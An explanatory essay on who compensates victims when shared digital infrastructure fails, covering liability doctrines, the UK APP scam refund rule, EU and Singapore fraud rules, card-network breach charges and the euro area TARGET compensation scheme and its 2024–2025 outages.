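# Who compensates victims when shared digital infrastructure fails at scale

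## What a systemic failure is and what a compensation scheme must decide

Shared digital infrastructure is a digital service that many organisations build on, so one fault in it reaches all of them. Examples include payment systems, digital identity schemes, the certificate authorities that vouch for websites, and large AI models. When one fails, thousands or millions of people can lose money at about the same time, and most have no contract with the operator, the body that runs the service. Compensation varies widely by field. European banks must refund most unauthorised payments almost at once. Someone who loses money through a bad website certificate may have nobody obvious to claim from, and the rules for AI models are still developing.

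### Four examples

Brazil's central bank runs Pix, an instant-payment system through which customers of competing banks send each other money. If Pix stops, customers of every bank lose the service, even if their own bank's computers are working. In India, a state agency runs Aadhaar, an identity system that links a number to each person's fingerprints and iris scans. Banks and welfare offices rely on its checks, so a false "no match" can leave a person without a payment they are owed.

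A certificate authority checks who controls a website and signs a certificate, a small file that a visitor's browser inspects before it shows the padlock. As Arnbak and van Eijk (2012) note in *Certificate Authority Collapse*, any authority can sign a certificate for any web address, and the browser will accept it. They cite an estimate that about 650 organisations in more than fifty jurisdictions had this power at the time. A careless authority can therefore endanger visitors to a website whose owner has never dealt with it.

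The AI case concerns foundation models, which are large models trained for general use that many other products run on. The provider makes the model available, and a deployer builds it into a product for others. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. If the chatbot gives wrong health information, the local firm's responsibility is fairly clear, but Meta's is not.

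### Three ways to fail

A shared service can stop, keep running but give wrong results, or be taken over by an attacker who uses it against the people who trust it. The third happened in 2011 at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. The attackers obtained valid-looking certificates for addresses that included google.com, although Google was not a DigiNotar customer.

The type of failure affects how easily victims can be compensated. An outage has a clear start and end, so a rule can base payment on how long it lasted. Wrong results may come to light months later, one victim at a time, and each victim then has to show that the error caused the loss. After a takeover, the money is usually with a criminal whom nobody can find. The operator will say that it is a victim too, and the dispute will then be about whether its defences were good enough.

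### A million losses, or one fault

If a million bank customers each fall for a separate, unrelated fraud in a year, the banks see about 2,700 cases a day. They can predict next month's bill fairly well and recover it through their prices. These losses are independent, meaning that one customer's loss doesn't make another's more or less likely.

A systemic failure is a single fault that causes losses to many users at about the same time. Suppose a fault in a payment system causes a million losses in one afternoon. These losses are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together because they share a cause. The total may be no larger than in the fraud example, but the claims all arrive in the same week, while the staff who would check them are busy repairing the system. The firm that owes the refunds may also be short of cash because of the same fault. An insurer gains little from having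 a million customers if they all claim at once. A refund rule's good record on everyday fraud therefore does not show that it would work in a systemic failure.

### Who can claim, and on what terms

The operator's direct customers, such as the bank that connects to the payment system, the website owner who buys the certificate and the deployer who pays for access to the model, have a contract and can claim under it, though only up to a low limit. A downstream user depends on the infrastructure through someone else's product and usually has no contract with the operator. Downstream users include relying parties, the people or firms that trust a certificate or an identity check made by someone else. To claim without a contract, downstream users need either a special statute or tort law, which covers wrongs between people whether or not they have an agreement.

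How much tort law helps victims depends on the standard of liability. For example, an identity agency might install a faulty update, and an online shop might lose a day's sales because its customers cannot log in.

- Under fault-based liability the agency pays only if it acted intentionally or carelessly, and the shop has to prove that. The evidence, such as test records and internal messages, is in the agency's hands.
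- Under presumed fault the agency must prove that it was not at fault. If nobody can work out what went wrong, the agency pays.
- Under strict liability the agency pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution.

Two further rules can be added to any of these. The first is channelling, which directs all claims for an event to one party, even if others contributed to it. The shop would claim from the agency even if a contractor wrote the faulty code, and the agency could then pursue the contractor. Nuclear liability law works this way, and Tran counts it among the ideas that might carry over to AI.

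A liability cap is the most that a payer can owe. In a systemic failure, it matters a lot whether the cap applies per claim, per customer or per event. If a million people lose €40 each, a cap of €1,000 per customer still lets everyone recover in full, and the operator owes €40 million. A cap of €10 million per event, although it is a much larger sum, leaves each person with only €10.

### Money and nothing else

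Even strict liability may not help the shop, because it has suffered pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts are reluctant to award compensation for such loss when it results from carelessness, mainly because one mistake can affect an unlimited number of people and because courts expect people to protect themselves by contract.

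The standard English illustration is *Spartan Steel and Alloys Ltd. v Martin & Co (Contractors) Ltd* (1972), a Court of Appeal case about a power cut. Contractors admitted carelessly digging through the cable that supplied a steel factory in Birmingham, which left the factory without electricity for 14 hours. Metal in the furnace lost £368 of its value, and the factory lost £400 of profit on that batch and £1,767 on four more batches that it had no power to melt. The court awarded £768 for the spoiled batch and the profit on it, but refused the £1,767 because that loss did not follow from any physical damage.

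Lord Denning, one of the three judges, acknowledged that this was a choice of policy. He reasoned that people put up with power cuts, and most make up the lost work the next day. If courts allowed such claims, he said, there would be "no end" of them, many inflated and almost impossible to check. He thought the whole community should bear many small losses rather than one contractor bear the total. Lord Justice Edmund Davies disagreed, arguing that a careless party should pay for any loss, physical or financial, that was a direct and foreseeable result.

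Lord Denning's reasoning rests on the assumption that the supply usually returns within hours and the losses are not very large. That is true of many digital outages but plainly not of some takeovers. His point about the community is also a decent argument for a compensation fund, since without one each loss stays with whoever suffered it.

According to the law review article *Keep it Simple*, courts around the world, not only in England, generally refuse to compensate pure economic loss caused by carelessness. A German court gave a similar reason in its judgment on another damaged power cable, available in English from the University of Texas School of Law: if the duty extended to everyone a power cut could harm, there would be no limit to who was protected.

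*The Economic Loss Rule* (Farnsworth, 2016) shows that American courts routinely both award and dismiss tort claims for pure economic loss, so the bar is not complete. Farnsworth finds two good reasons for refusal. If the parties have a contract, or people in their position could be expected to make one, the contract should settle who bears the risk. And liability without a foreseeable limit might drive firms out of useful activities altogether. Where neither reason applies, he sees no case for a general presumption against the victim.

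Under one exception he describes, a person can sue a defendant who acted to give that person something to rely on, such as an accountant whose audit a company sends to investors. A website certificate looks similar, because it exists so that strangers can rely on it. A payment system or a general-purpose AI model fits the exception much less well.

### Why small losses go unclaimed

A right to compensation is worth little if using it costs more than the loss. In the earlier example, a million people lose €40 each. If a lawsuit costs each of them €100 in fees and lost time, a person who wins is still €60 worse off than one who does nothing. If all of them sued, they would spend €100 million to recover €40 million. So nobody sues, and the party at fault avoids paying the €40 million in compensation.

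*Carnegie v. Household International, Inc* (Posner, 2004) was an American appeal ruling on 17 million borrowers with claims of roughly $15 to $30 each. Posner wrote that the realistic alternative to a joint action was "zero individual suits, as only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30." If one action on behalf of everyone cost €5 million, it would leave €35 million to share out.

Distributing the money is the next difficulty, because victims often have to file a claim and most do not. The Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) covers 149 American consumer settlements. The median claims rate was 9% and the weighted mean was 4%, according to Carlton Fields' *Take Notice FTC Reports on Claims Rates and Settlement Notices*. At 4%, only 40,000 of the million victims would claim, and they would collect €1.6 million of the €40 million lost.

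A recent British case concerned overcharging rather than a breakdown, but it raised the same problem of paying small sums to millions of people. Walter Merricks brought a claim against Mastercard for consumers who, he argued, had paid higher shop prices because of unlawful card fees. The case settled after eight years for £200 million, 1.4% of the original £14 billion claim, according to the New Law Journal's *Law digests* (2026). The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Walter Hugh Merricks CBE v Mastercard Incorporated and Others* (2025) puts the number of people entitled to a share at 44,154,157. An equal split would have given each person about £4.50.

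The settlement dealt with this by relying on most people not to claim. It set aside £100 million for consumers, and the claims administrator advised that about 5% of them, or 2.2 million people, would apply if the payment was large enough to be worth claiming. Those people would get £45 each, and the other 42 million would get nothing. The company that had funded the lawsuit went to court to seek more than the tribunal had allowed it. It lost in June 2026, and Monckton Chambers' *Merricks’ Collective Settlement Proceedings* (2026) gives its total return as £68 million, or 34% of the settlement. Payments to consumers could go ahead only after that ruling.

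### The seven choices

Every compensation scheme, whether a statute, a contract or an industry agreement, has to settle the same seven matters.

1. What event triggers payment. It might be an outage longer than a set number of hours, a transfer that the customer did not authorise, or a court's finding that someone broke a duty.
2. Who pays first. This is the party the victim has to find. It can be the victim's own bank, the operator, an insurer, the state, or a pool, in which several firms agree to share the losses that any one of them causes or suffers.
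3. What the victim must prove. At one extreme the payer already holds the records and the victim need do nothing. At the other the victim must prove carelessness, causation and the exact amount.
4. Which losses count. A scheme may cover stolen money only, or also missed sales, late-payment charges and wasted time.
5. How much the victim receives. The options are the full loss, a fixed sum, or the loss up to a cap.
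6. How fast the money arrives. The range runs from one working day to the decade or so of the Mastercard case.
7. Who bears the cost in the end. The first payer may recover the money from whoever caused the failure, claim on insurance, raise its prices or turn to taxpayers.

The choices constrain each other. A scheme can pay within a day only if victims have little to prove, and a payer who cannot check claims will want a fixed sum or a low cap. A scheme can make the victim's own bank pay first without blaming it, if the bank can realistically recover the money later.

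### Paying victims and preventing failures

Compensation rules aim to pay the people who lost money and to give operators a reason to avoid the next failure. A scheme can do well on the first aim and badly on the second. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international no-fault schemes promised to pay people injured by a vaccine without requiring proof that the manufacturer had done anything wrong. Tran credits these schemes with fast and predictable payment, including in countries with weak courts, but also notes that they let manufacturers prioritize fast deployment over working out their liability in each country. That may well have been the right trade in a pandemic, but it is harder to defend for a commercial AI provider. Tran also warns that state-backed schemes could leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits.

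The Mastercard settlement leans towards deterrence instead. Mastercard owes £200 million whether 1% or 10% of consumers claim, so the cost to the company, and any deterrent effect, does not depend on how many victims are paid. Discussing Posner's rulings in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, Klerman writes that without joint actions, wrongs that do a little harm to a great many people would go undeterred. Prevention can also work without compensation. When browser makers stop accepting certificates from an authority that has failed, they protect future visitors and put the authority's business at risk, but people who have already lost money get none of it back.

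## Refunding payment fraud without proof that the bank was at fault

The United Kingdom has a refund rule meant to pay victims quickly and to charge the firms that could have stopped the loss. It covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The victim may be paying for goods that do not exist, buying into a fake investment or obeying a caller who claims to be from the bank. Victims used to have no general right to a refund because they had approved the payments themselves. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims, even if the firm did nothing wrong. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect*, that no other country required this.

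The rule goes further than strict liability because it makes the bank pay for harm that a criminal caused. The bank pays because the victim can find it, it holds the records, and it may be able to block the next such payment.

A voluntary code came first, in 2019, but a victim's chances of a refund depended on which bank they used. In 2023, firms that had signed the code refunded 68% of what their customers lost, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Firms outside the code refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

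### A claim from start to finish

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out what happens when, for example, a woman transfers £1,000 as a deposit on a flat that turns out not to exist.

1. She reports the scam to her own bank, the sending firm. Her bank can refuse a claim that arrives more than 13 months after the last payment.
2. Within two hours the bank must alert the receiving firm, which holds the account that the money went to. The receiving firm can offer evidence, but the sending bank alone decides the claim.
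3. The bank has five business days to decide and pay. It can stop the clock while it waits for information it has requested, for example from her or from the other firm, but it must close the claim by the 35th business day.
4. It refunds her, and may keep back an excess of up to £100.
5. Only then can it bill the receiving firm for half. That firm has five business days to pay.

If her bank applies the full excess, she gets £900 and each firm pays £450. If it waives the excess, she gets £1,000, but the receiving firm still owes only £450, so her bank pays the remaining £550.

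The regulator allowed the excess because it worried about moral hazard, the risk that people take less care when someone else will cover the loss. It split the cost of refunds because fraudsters need accounts to receive the money, and the firms that provided those accounts had little financial reason to look for them.

A firm must refund at most £85,000 per claim, the same as the UK's guarantee on bank deposits when the rule began. The regulator expected this limit to cover 99.8% of scams in full by number and 90% by value, while protecting payment firms from very large bills.

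A bank can refuse a claim if the customer took part in the fraud or, through gross negligence, fell short of what the regulator calls the consumer standard of caution. Under this standard, customers should pay attention to specific warnings, report promptly, answer reasonable questions and agree to a police report. The bank must prove gross negligence, which the regulator describes as a "significant degree of carelessness", and can't use its contract terms to shift that burden to the customer. Neither the standard nor the excess applies to people whose circumstances made them especially vulnerable to the scam.

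A customer who disagrees with the decision can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent complaints body. The regulator also made firms include the right to a refund in their customer contracts, so a customer can enforce it in court.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule protects individuals, charities and very small businesses. It applies to Faster Payments, which carries most everyday transfers, and CHAPS, which people use for house purchases and other large payments. Both accounts must be in the UK, so the rule does not cover transfers abroad.

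The refund rule doesn't cover a common form of cryptocurrency scam, in which the victim moves money to their own account at a crypto exchange and then sends the fraudster cryptocurrency from there. The bank transfer went where the customer intended, and the theft happened on a system outside the rule. The rule also doesn't cover transfers between two customers of the same bank, because they don't pass through Faster Payments. The consumer group Which? (2026) points to sharp increases in scams that use same-bank and international transfers.

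Banks also have to separate scams from civil disputes. A customer whose builder is genuine but does poor work has a consumer complaint and no claim under this rule, whereas a builder who never intended to turn up is running a scam. Banks have five days to decide and may find it hard to tell the two apart.

The definition assumes that the fraudster deceived a person. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the London security think tank RUSI, raises the question of who should bear the loss when the fraudster deceives an AI agent that pays on someone's behalf.

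### Why the refund rate is both 65% and 88%

Published refund rates differ mainly because they divide by different totals.

| Share refunded | Source and period | Losses counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 61% | Seers, 2025 | All reported scam transfers, including business and international payments |
| 65% | Frontier Economics, January to September 2025 | Confirmed UK consumer scams over Faster Payments, including most of those that the rule excludes |
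| 88% | Payment Systems Regulator (2026), October 2024 to March 2026 | Only claims that the customer's bank accepted as reimbursable |

The 88% figure is the better guide to whether banks pay the claims they accept. It is below 100% because the total includes excesses, losses above the cap and individual payments that a bank rejected within an otherwise valid claim. For someone who has just lost money and doesn't know whether the rule applies, 65% is more realistic. Customers made about 438,300 claims in those 18 months, and banks treated about 301,500 as reimbursable. The 88% excludes the rest, almost a third of claims, so a bank could wrongly reject more claims as out of scope without lowering it. The Payment Systems Regulator has also announced a 97% figure for claims within the rule, without explaining the calculation.

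Firms have closed most claims quickly. The regulator's dashboard, updated in July 2026, shows that they closed 82% within five business days and 98% within 35. They refunded £316 million over the 18 months, or roughly £1,050 per reimbursable claim.

Refund rates vary widely between firms. Frontier Economics found that former members of the voluntary code refunded between 48% and 94% of scam losses, and other firms between 21% and 45%. Some of this variation comes from differences in record-keeping and in how many of a firm's customers fall for crypto scams. But firms also apply the same rule differently. One rejected more than 25% of claims for lack of caution, while others never used that exception. Firms classed between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable. Former members of the code charged an excess in 53% of cases, and other firms in 93%.

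The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) planned to consult in December 2026 on clearer guidance, including on the standard of caution and civil disputes, and on how to handle claims that banks can't resolve within 35 business days. It expected to publish its decisions in May 2027.

### The first year

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics, a consultancy, to find out whether the rule had worked. The rule took effect for every firm on the same day, so there was no control group of similar firms without it. Frontier instead used a theory-based design. It set out how the rule ought to work (refunds cost firms money, so they invest in controls, which reduce fraud) and checked each link using data from 23 firms, 25 interviews and a survey.

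Frontier compared the first twelve months under the rule with April to December 2023, before firms had begun to prepare. After adjusting for the usual summer peak, it found that the value of scams was about 21% lower under the rule, equivalent to £73 million a year. To compare the two periods fairly, Frontier counted only scams that victims reported within six months. This excludes many investment frauds, which may take victims 18 months on average to report.

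Differences between firms give some reason to credit the rule. Receiving firms had rarely paid anything before, so the 50:50 split gave them a new reason to prevent fraud. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52% and 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23% and some made no progress. Interviews fit this account too. One firm that had not joined the code said the new liability was the main reason it invested in fraud controls.

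That isn't conclusive. Firms with unusually high fraud rates in one period tend to have lower rates in the next whatever the rules are, and they also had the most room to improve. Frontier Economics notes that another law, which let firms hold suspicious payments for longer, took effect on 30 October 2024, three weeks after the refund rule. It concludes that the refund rule drove the fall "at least partially". In its announcement, the regulator attributed the whole £73 million to the policy, which is more than the evidence supports.

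The firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on extra fraud prevention, claims handling and reporting. Their total refund bill did not change, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller amount of fraud. Subtracting the extra spending from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

Frontier then added two less certain items. If scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the benefit rises by £18 million. If the rule caused all of the recent growth in international scams, the benefit falls by £39 million. With both included, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the true figure is positive, since fraud would probably have grown without the rule. On these figures, though, the rule may have done little better than break even in its first year. The gain to victims is clearer,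 with Frontier valuing the increase in the refund rate, from 54% to 65%, at £39 million a year.

### What the critics say

In Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'*, Silvija Krupena of RedCompass Labs says that the rule has helped victims but has not reduced fraud. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, agrees. It responded to the evaluation by citing its own figures, which show that losses rose by 19% in 2025.

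Both sets of figures can be right because UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier dates it by when the customer sent the money. Money sent to a fake investment in early 2024 can therefore appear as a 2025 loss in UK Finance's data. UK Finance correctly replies that Frontier's method misses scams that take a long time to come to light. When Frontier re-sorted its data by claim date and removed investment scams, its figures broadly matched UK Finance's.

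Newer figures are harder to explain by dates alone. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to these scams were 22% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and case numbers were 25% higher. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which people tend to notice when the goods don't arrive. The figures suggest that the first-year fall may not have lasted, but they include payments outside the rule, so they don't prove that the rule has stopped working.

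Critics also complain that the rule has pushed fraud elsewhere. Losses on international transfers were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The timing is consistent with that complaint, and most of the people Frontier interviewed thought fraudsters were adapting. Scams through crypto exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period, but that growth began in 2023, well before the rule, and may partly reflect the growth of crypto itself. The rule seems likely to have displaced some fraud, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

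There is less support for the fear that refunds make customers careless. Over the 18 months, banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of caution, and Frontier found that they rejected 0.2% because the customer was the fraudster. Neither figure settles the matter, since banks told Frontier that the caution exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. Low awareness is a better reason to doubt that refunds have changed behaviour. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed, and people are unlikely to take more risks because of a refund they have never heard of. This could change as awareness grows, so the first year wasn't much of a test.

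The banks have a stronger argument about online platforms and telecom companies, which contribute nothing to refunds under the UK rule, even when a fraudulent advertisement started the fraud. According to Business Quarter, 58% of cases in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16% through telecom networks. Each channel accounted for a third of the money lost.

### Refunding first and arguing later

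An older and stronger rule covers unauthorised payments, which someone else makes without the customer's consent, for example with a stolen card number. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes how far the rule goes. A customer of a Polish bank was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a fake copy of the bank's website. She entered her login details, which the thief used to take about €700. The bank refused to refund her, arguing that she had been grossly negligent.

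The court ruled in October 2026 that the bank had to pay first anyway. A bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities. If it believes the customer was grossly negligent, it can seek the money back afterwards, but it has to prove the negligence. The court reasoned that if banks could withhold the refund, customers would have to start legal proceedings themselves, with the cost that involves.

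Under the UK scam rule, a bank can investigate for up to 35 business days while the customer waits, whereas under the EU rule the customer has the money during the dispute. If the UK bank refuses a refund, the customer has to complain. British banks must also refund unauthorised payments, and UK Finance says they do so in full in more than 98% of cases. With card payments, the bank may not bear the final cost, because the card networks' rules often let it reclaim a disputed payment from the merchant's side.

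The distinction between the two kinds of fraud can look arbitrary to a victim. If the fake buyer had persuaded the Polish customer to send the €700 herself, the payment would have counted as authorised and the EU refund duty would generally not have applied.

### Bringing in platforms and telecom firms

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would narrow that gap. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. The regulation will apply only after formal adoption and a transition period of more than a year, so the 2015 directive that the court interpreted still governs payments made in 2026.

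Under the agreed terms, a bank must refund a customer tricked by a fraudster impersonating that bank, if the customer reports the fraud to the police and to the bank. A bank is also liable if it failed to put proper fraud controls in place. These terms are narrower than the UK rule, because a person who falls for a fake shop or a false romance gets no automatic refund.

The regulation holds online platforms more responsible than UK rules do. If a platform doesn't remove fraudulent content after someone reports it, the platform must compensate the banks that refunded the victims. Very large platforms and search engines must also check that advertisers of financial services are legally authorised to offer them. The victim still deals only with the bank, which then has to show what the platform knew and when. That may be difficult if an advertisement ran for only a few hours, or if nobody reported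 it until after the theft.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, gives duties to both banks and telecom firms. It covers only fraud in which a victim follows a link to a fake website and enters login details that the thief then uses. Banks must, among other things, send real-time alerts about outgoing payments, block high-risk actions for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token, and let customers report fraud and freeze their accounts at any hour. Telecom firms' duties include blocking text messages that contain known phishing links.

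After a theft, the first step is to check whether the bank met its duties. If it missed one that matters to the case, it pays the whole loss. If it met them all, the next step is to check the telecom firm's duties. If both firms met their duties, the customer bears the loss, though other routes of complaint remain open. For example, a person who loses S$5,000 through a fake delivery message gets it all back if the bank failed to send an alert, but nothing if the bank sent the alert while the person was asleep.

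This is a form of fault-based liability with the standard of care written down in advance. Firms know exactly what to do, and checking whether they did it is simpler than a court case about what a careful bank would have done. But they have little financial reason to do more than the list requires, and fraudsters can change methods faster than a regulator can rewrite it. The UK rule makes firms pay for whatever fraud gets through, so it leaves them to work out how to reduce it.

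### After a shop loses its customers' card numbers

All of these rules treat each fraud as a separate case. The card networks also have rules for frauds with a common cause, when hackers break into a merchant's systems and copy its customers' card details. The customers' banks refund them as usual, so the banks lose money because of a merchant with which they have no direct contract.

Visa and Mastercard use a chain of contracts to compensate banks for fraud after a merchant loses card data. If an investigation finds that the merchant lost the data and had broken the industry's security standard, the network estimates how much extra fraud followed. It charges that sum, plus some of the cost of replacing cards, to the merchant's bank or payment processor and passes the money to the banks that issued the cards. The merchant's bank or processor then recovers it from the merchant. No bank has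 to prove carelessness in court or trace each fraud to the break-in.

A 2016 American judgment, *P.F. Chang's China Bistro v. Federal Insurance*, describes the charges that followed when hackers took about 60,000 card numbers from a restaurant chain. Mastercard charged the chain's processor about $1.9 million: $1.7 million for fraud, $163,000 for notifying customers and replacing cards, and a $50,000 fee. The chain reimbursed the processor, as their contract required.

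Banks that sue for more than the formula gives them have had mixed results. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), a US appeals court rejected claims against a supermarket chain that had lost data on 2.4 million cards, reasoning that the banks had already accepted the card networks' system for sharing such losses. The ruling fits Farnsworth's view that contracts, where they exist, should determine who bears such losses.

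### One fault, a million claims

The largest test of the card rules came from shared infrastructure. Heartland, an American company that processed card payments for many merchants, disclosed in 2009 that hackers had taken data on more than 100 million cards. In 2010 it agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that issued Visa cards and up to $41.4 million to those that issued Mastercard, which together came to about a dollar a card at most. The system coped partly because thieves can't use 100 million card numbers in one day, and banks could cancel cards before most were misused.

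The UK rule has not been tested by a large-scale failure of shared infrastructure. The frauds it covers are mostly independent of each other, and each loss is easy to establish because the amount is on the customer's bank statement. Frontier Economics found no sign that refunds had left the sector short of cash, but there were only about 24,000 claims a month. A million claims in one afternoon would equal more than three years of claims at that rate. At the average refund so far, they would cost just over £1 billion, and the £85,000 cap per claim would do little to reduce that total.

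The 50:50 split could make matters worse. If the stolen money went through accounts at one small payment firm, that firm would owe about half a billion pounds within five business days of being billed. If it collapsed, the sending banks would already have refunded their customers and would have to absorb that firm's half as well.

Many systemic failures would not trigger the scam rule. If an attacker took money directly from customers' accounts, the payments would be unauthorised, so the banks would have to refund them by the next business day, with no £85,000 cap. If a payment system stopped working, it could cause losses such as a missed sale or a late rent payment, but no money would have been taken from customers' accounts for the banks to refund.

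## Fixed compensation when the payment system itself stops

Victims of an outage lose money because of the delay, so there is no stolen sum to refund. Their losses differ and can be hard to prove. Some operators and regulators therefore use a fixed tariff, which sets compensation by a formula decided in advance, regardless of the actual loss. Claimants have to show that a payment was late, but not how much the delay cost them.

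The euro area's central banks use a tariff for TARGET, the group of systems through which banks settle payments with each other. Its main system for large payments, T2, settled about 431,000 euro payments worth €1.9 trillion on an average day in 2025, according to the European Central Bank's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* (2026). T2 also matters to ordinary customers, because banks made about 65% of those payments for customers, and half of all payments were under €6,770.

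### Who can claim, and how much

Only participants, meaning banks and other institutions with their own TARGET accounts, can claim. At the end of 2025, 951 of them held accounts for euro payments in T2. The scheme does not entitle a company to compensation when its payment gets stuck, or require the company's bank to pass on any money it receives.

The National Bank of Belgium publishes the full terms in NBB's *TARGET Compensation Scheme*. A paying bank can claim if, because of a technical malfunction, its order did not settle on the business day on which TARGET accepted it. An amendment by the ECB (2024) added orders that the bank could not submit at all. The bank can receive two sums:

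- An administration fee of €50 for the first unsettled order, €25 for each of the next four and €12.50 for each one after that. The count restarts for each receiving bank, so twenty stuck orders to the same bank earn €337.50.
- Interest for the delay. The reference rate is the lower of €STR, which tracks what euro area banks pay to borrow overnight, and the rate that the central banks charge for overnight loans.

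Suppose a €100 million order settles one day late when the reference rate is 2.4%. Money markets usually count a year as 360 days, so the interest is €100 million × 0.024 ÷ 360, or about €6,667. With the €50 fee, the bank gets €6,717. It gets the same amount even if its customer loses a deal to buy a company because the money was late, and the customer gets nothing.

| Order settled one day late | Fee | Interest at 2.4% |
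| --- | --- | --- |
| €6,770 (the median in 2025) | €50 | €0.45 |
| €4.5 million (the average) | €50 | €300 |
| €100 million | €50 | €6,667 |

In practice the interest compensation is often lower because the paying bank still has the money during the delay. The central bank deducts any interest the bank earned by depositing the money there overnight. It pays no interest compensation on money the bank lent in the market or used to meet its minimum reserves, the balance every bank must hold at the central bank. Since 17 June 2026, the central banks have automatically paid their deposit rate on spare money left in TARGET accounts overnight, which will probably cancel most interest claims by paying banks and leave them with the fee.

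A receiving bank can also claim the fee. It gets interest only if it had to borrow from the central bank because of the malfunction, or had no reasonable way to borrow in the market.

### The terms of the offer

The ECB's *Infoguide R2026.JUN Part 1 Fundamentals* sets out the timetable for claims. A bank must claim within four weeks of the malfunction and submit a separate form for each bank at the other end of the payments. Its national central bank has nine weeks from the malfunction to assess the claims. The ECB's Governing Council, which includes the governors of all the euro area's central banks, then has five weeks to decide. The bank then has four weeks to accept the offer, and not replying counts as refusal.

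A bank can therefore wait more than three months for €50. Claiming may not be worth the effort, especially in Germany, where the Bundesbank's *TARGET Compensation Scheme* tells banks to email the form and then post a signed copy with supporting documents.

A bank that accepts the offer gives up every other claim against the central banks over that payment order, including claims for knock-on losses. It must also cover any later claim its customer makes against the central banks over the same payment, up to the amount of compensation the bank received. The central banks admit no liability by making an offer.

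A bank with a large loss can refuse the offer and sue. Under the ECB's (2022) participation rules, a central bank is liable for any loss if it acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. For ordinary carelessness, it owes at most the amount of the payment and the lost interest. It owes nothing for a technical failure that occurred despite reasonable precautions. A bank can claim the tariff, however, without proving that anyone was careless.

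### What a bad day would cost the central banks

An outage generates some of the money used for compensation. Banks that can't send payments have spare cash, which they may deposit with the central bank at a low rate, while banks that were expecting those payments may have to borrow from it at a higher rate. The central banks gain from both. Under the participation rules, they pool these gains to cover the compensation and share any remaining cost in proportion to their stakes in the ECB.

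The tariff also makes the worst case easy to estimate. If every euro payment in T2 on an average day in 2025 had settled one day late, interest at 2.4% would have been about €129 million. Even at €50 per order, fees would have added only €22 million. The total, roughly €150 million before any deductions, is small next to the €1.9 trillion in late payments.

There is a case for keeping compensation low. T2 aims only to cover its costs and had a surplus of about €1 million in 2025, so the central banks would bear any large bill and, through lower profits, pass most of it on to taxpayers. The claimants are financial institutions that can arrange spare credit in advance. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) cites Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who said that a payment system that never fails might cost more than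 tolerating a few hours of delay. These arguments assume that banks bear the losses, but many of the people who lose money in an outage are customers.

### October 2024: an invitation to claim

On the afternoon of 29 October 2024, a fault stopped banks from entering instructions on T2's screens, and another delayed automated messages. The central banks announced that they would keep T2 open for an extra hour, until 19:00, but it closed at 18:00 because of an internal error. Some banks could not make payments or place money on overnight deposit.

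The central banks apologised and invited claims, according to the Banque de France's *Incidents affectant le fonctionnement du T2 le 29 octobre 2024* (2024). They gave banks until 14 January 2025 to claim, eleven weeks instead of the usual four. A bank had to show that it had tried to make the transaction, and a call to its central bank during the outage was enough. Banks that had missed an overnight deposit could receive the full deposit rate, which the notice described as exceptional.

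The notice also described a way for many banks to recover the lost interest without making a claim. The money they had failed to deposit still counted towards their minimum reserves, which banks have to meet on average over several weeks. They could therefore hold less in reserve later in the period and deposit more.

The central banks have not published how many banks claimed or how much they paid.

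### February 2025: a ten-hour outage

A larger failure came four months later, on 27 February 2025, when a storage component and the mechanism that should have taken over from it stopped working at the same time. T2 was unavailable for around ten hours, and T2S, the system that settles securities trades, for about eight.

Staff first suspected a database error. Switching to the backup site would have copied such an error, so they spent hours looking for it before they found the hardware fault. An emergency channel handled a few dozen critical payments, which banks had to enter by hand. Reuters found that more than 15,000 people in Greece, most of them elderly and poor, received welfare payments late, and that many people in Austria received salaries or pensions late. A Dutch broker said that some of his clients had to pay interest on loans they never received, and that they planned to seek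 compensation from the ECB.

Only participants could claim under the scheme, which excluded the welfare recipients and any of the broker's clients who did not hold TARGET accounts themselves. Even for the banks, the tariff probably did not apply to most of the delayed payments.

The TARGET compensation scheme covers orders that did not settle on the business day on which TARGET accepted them. On the evening of the outage, the central banks moved the deadline for customer payments from 17:00 to 23:00 and for payments between banks from 18:00 to midnight, as the participation rules allow in exceptional circumstances. An order accepted in the morning and settled at 22:30 therefore seems to have settled on the same business day, and no fee or interest would be due. The scheme does not mention extended days, so a bank could argue otherwise, but I would not expect it to win on the wording.

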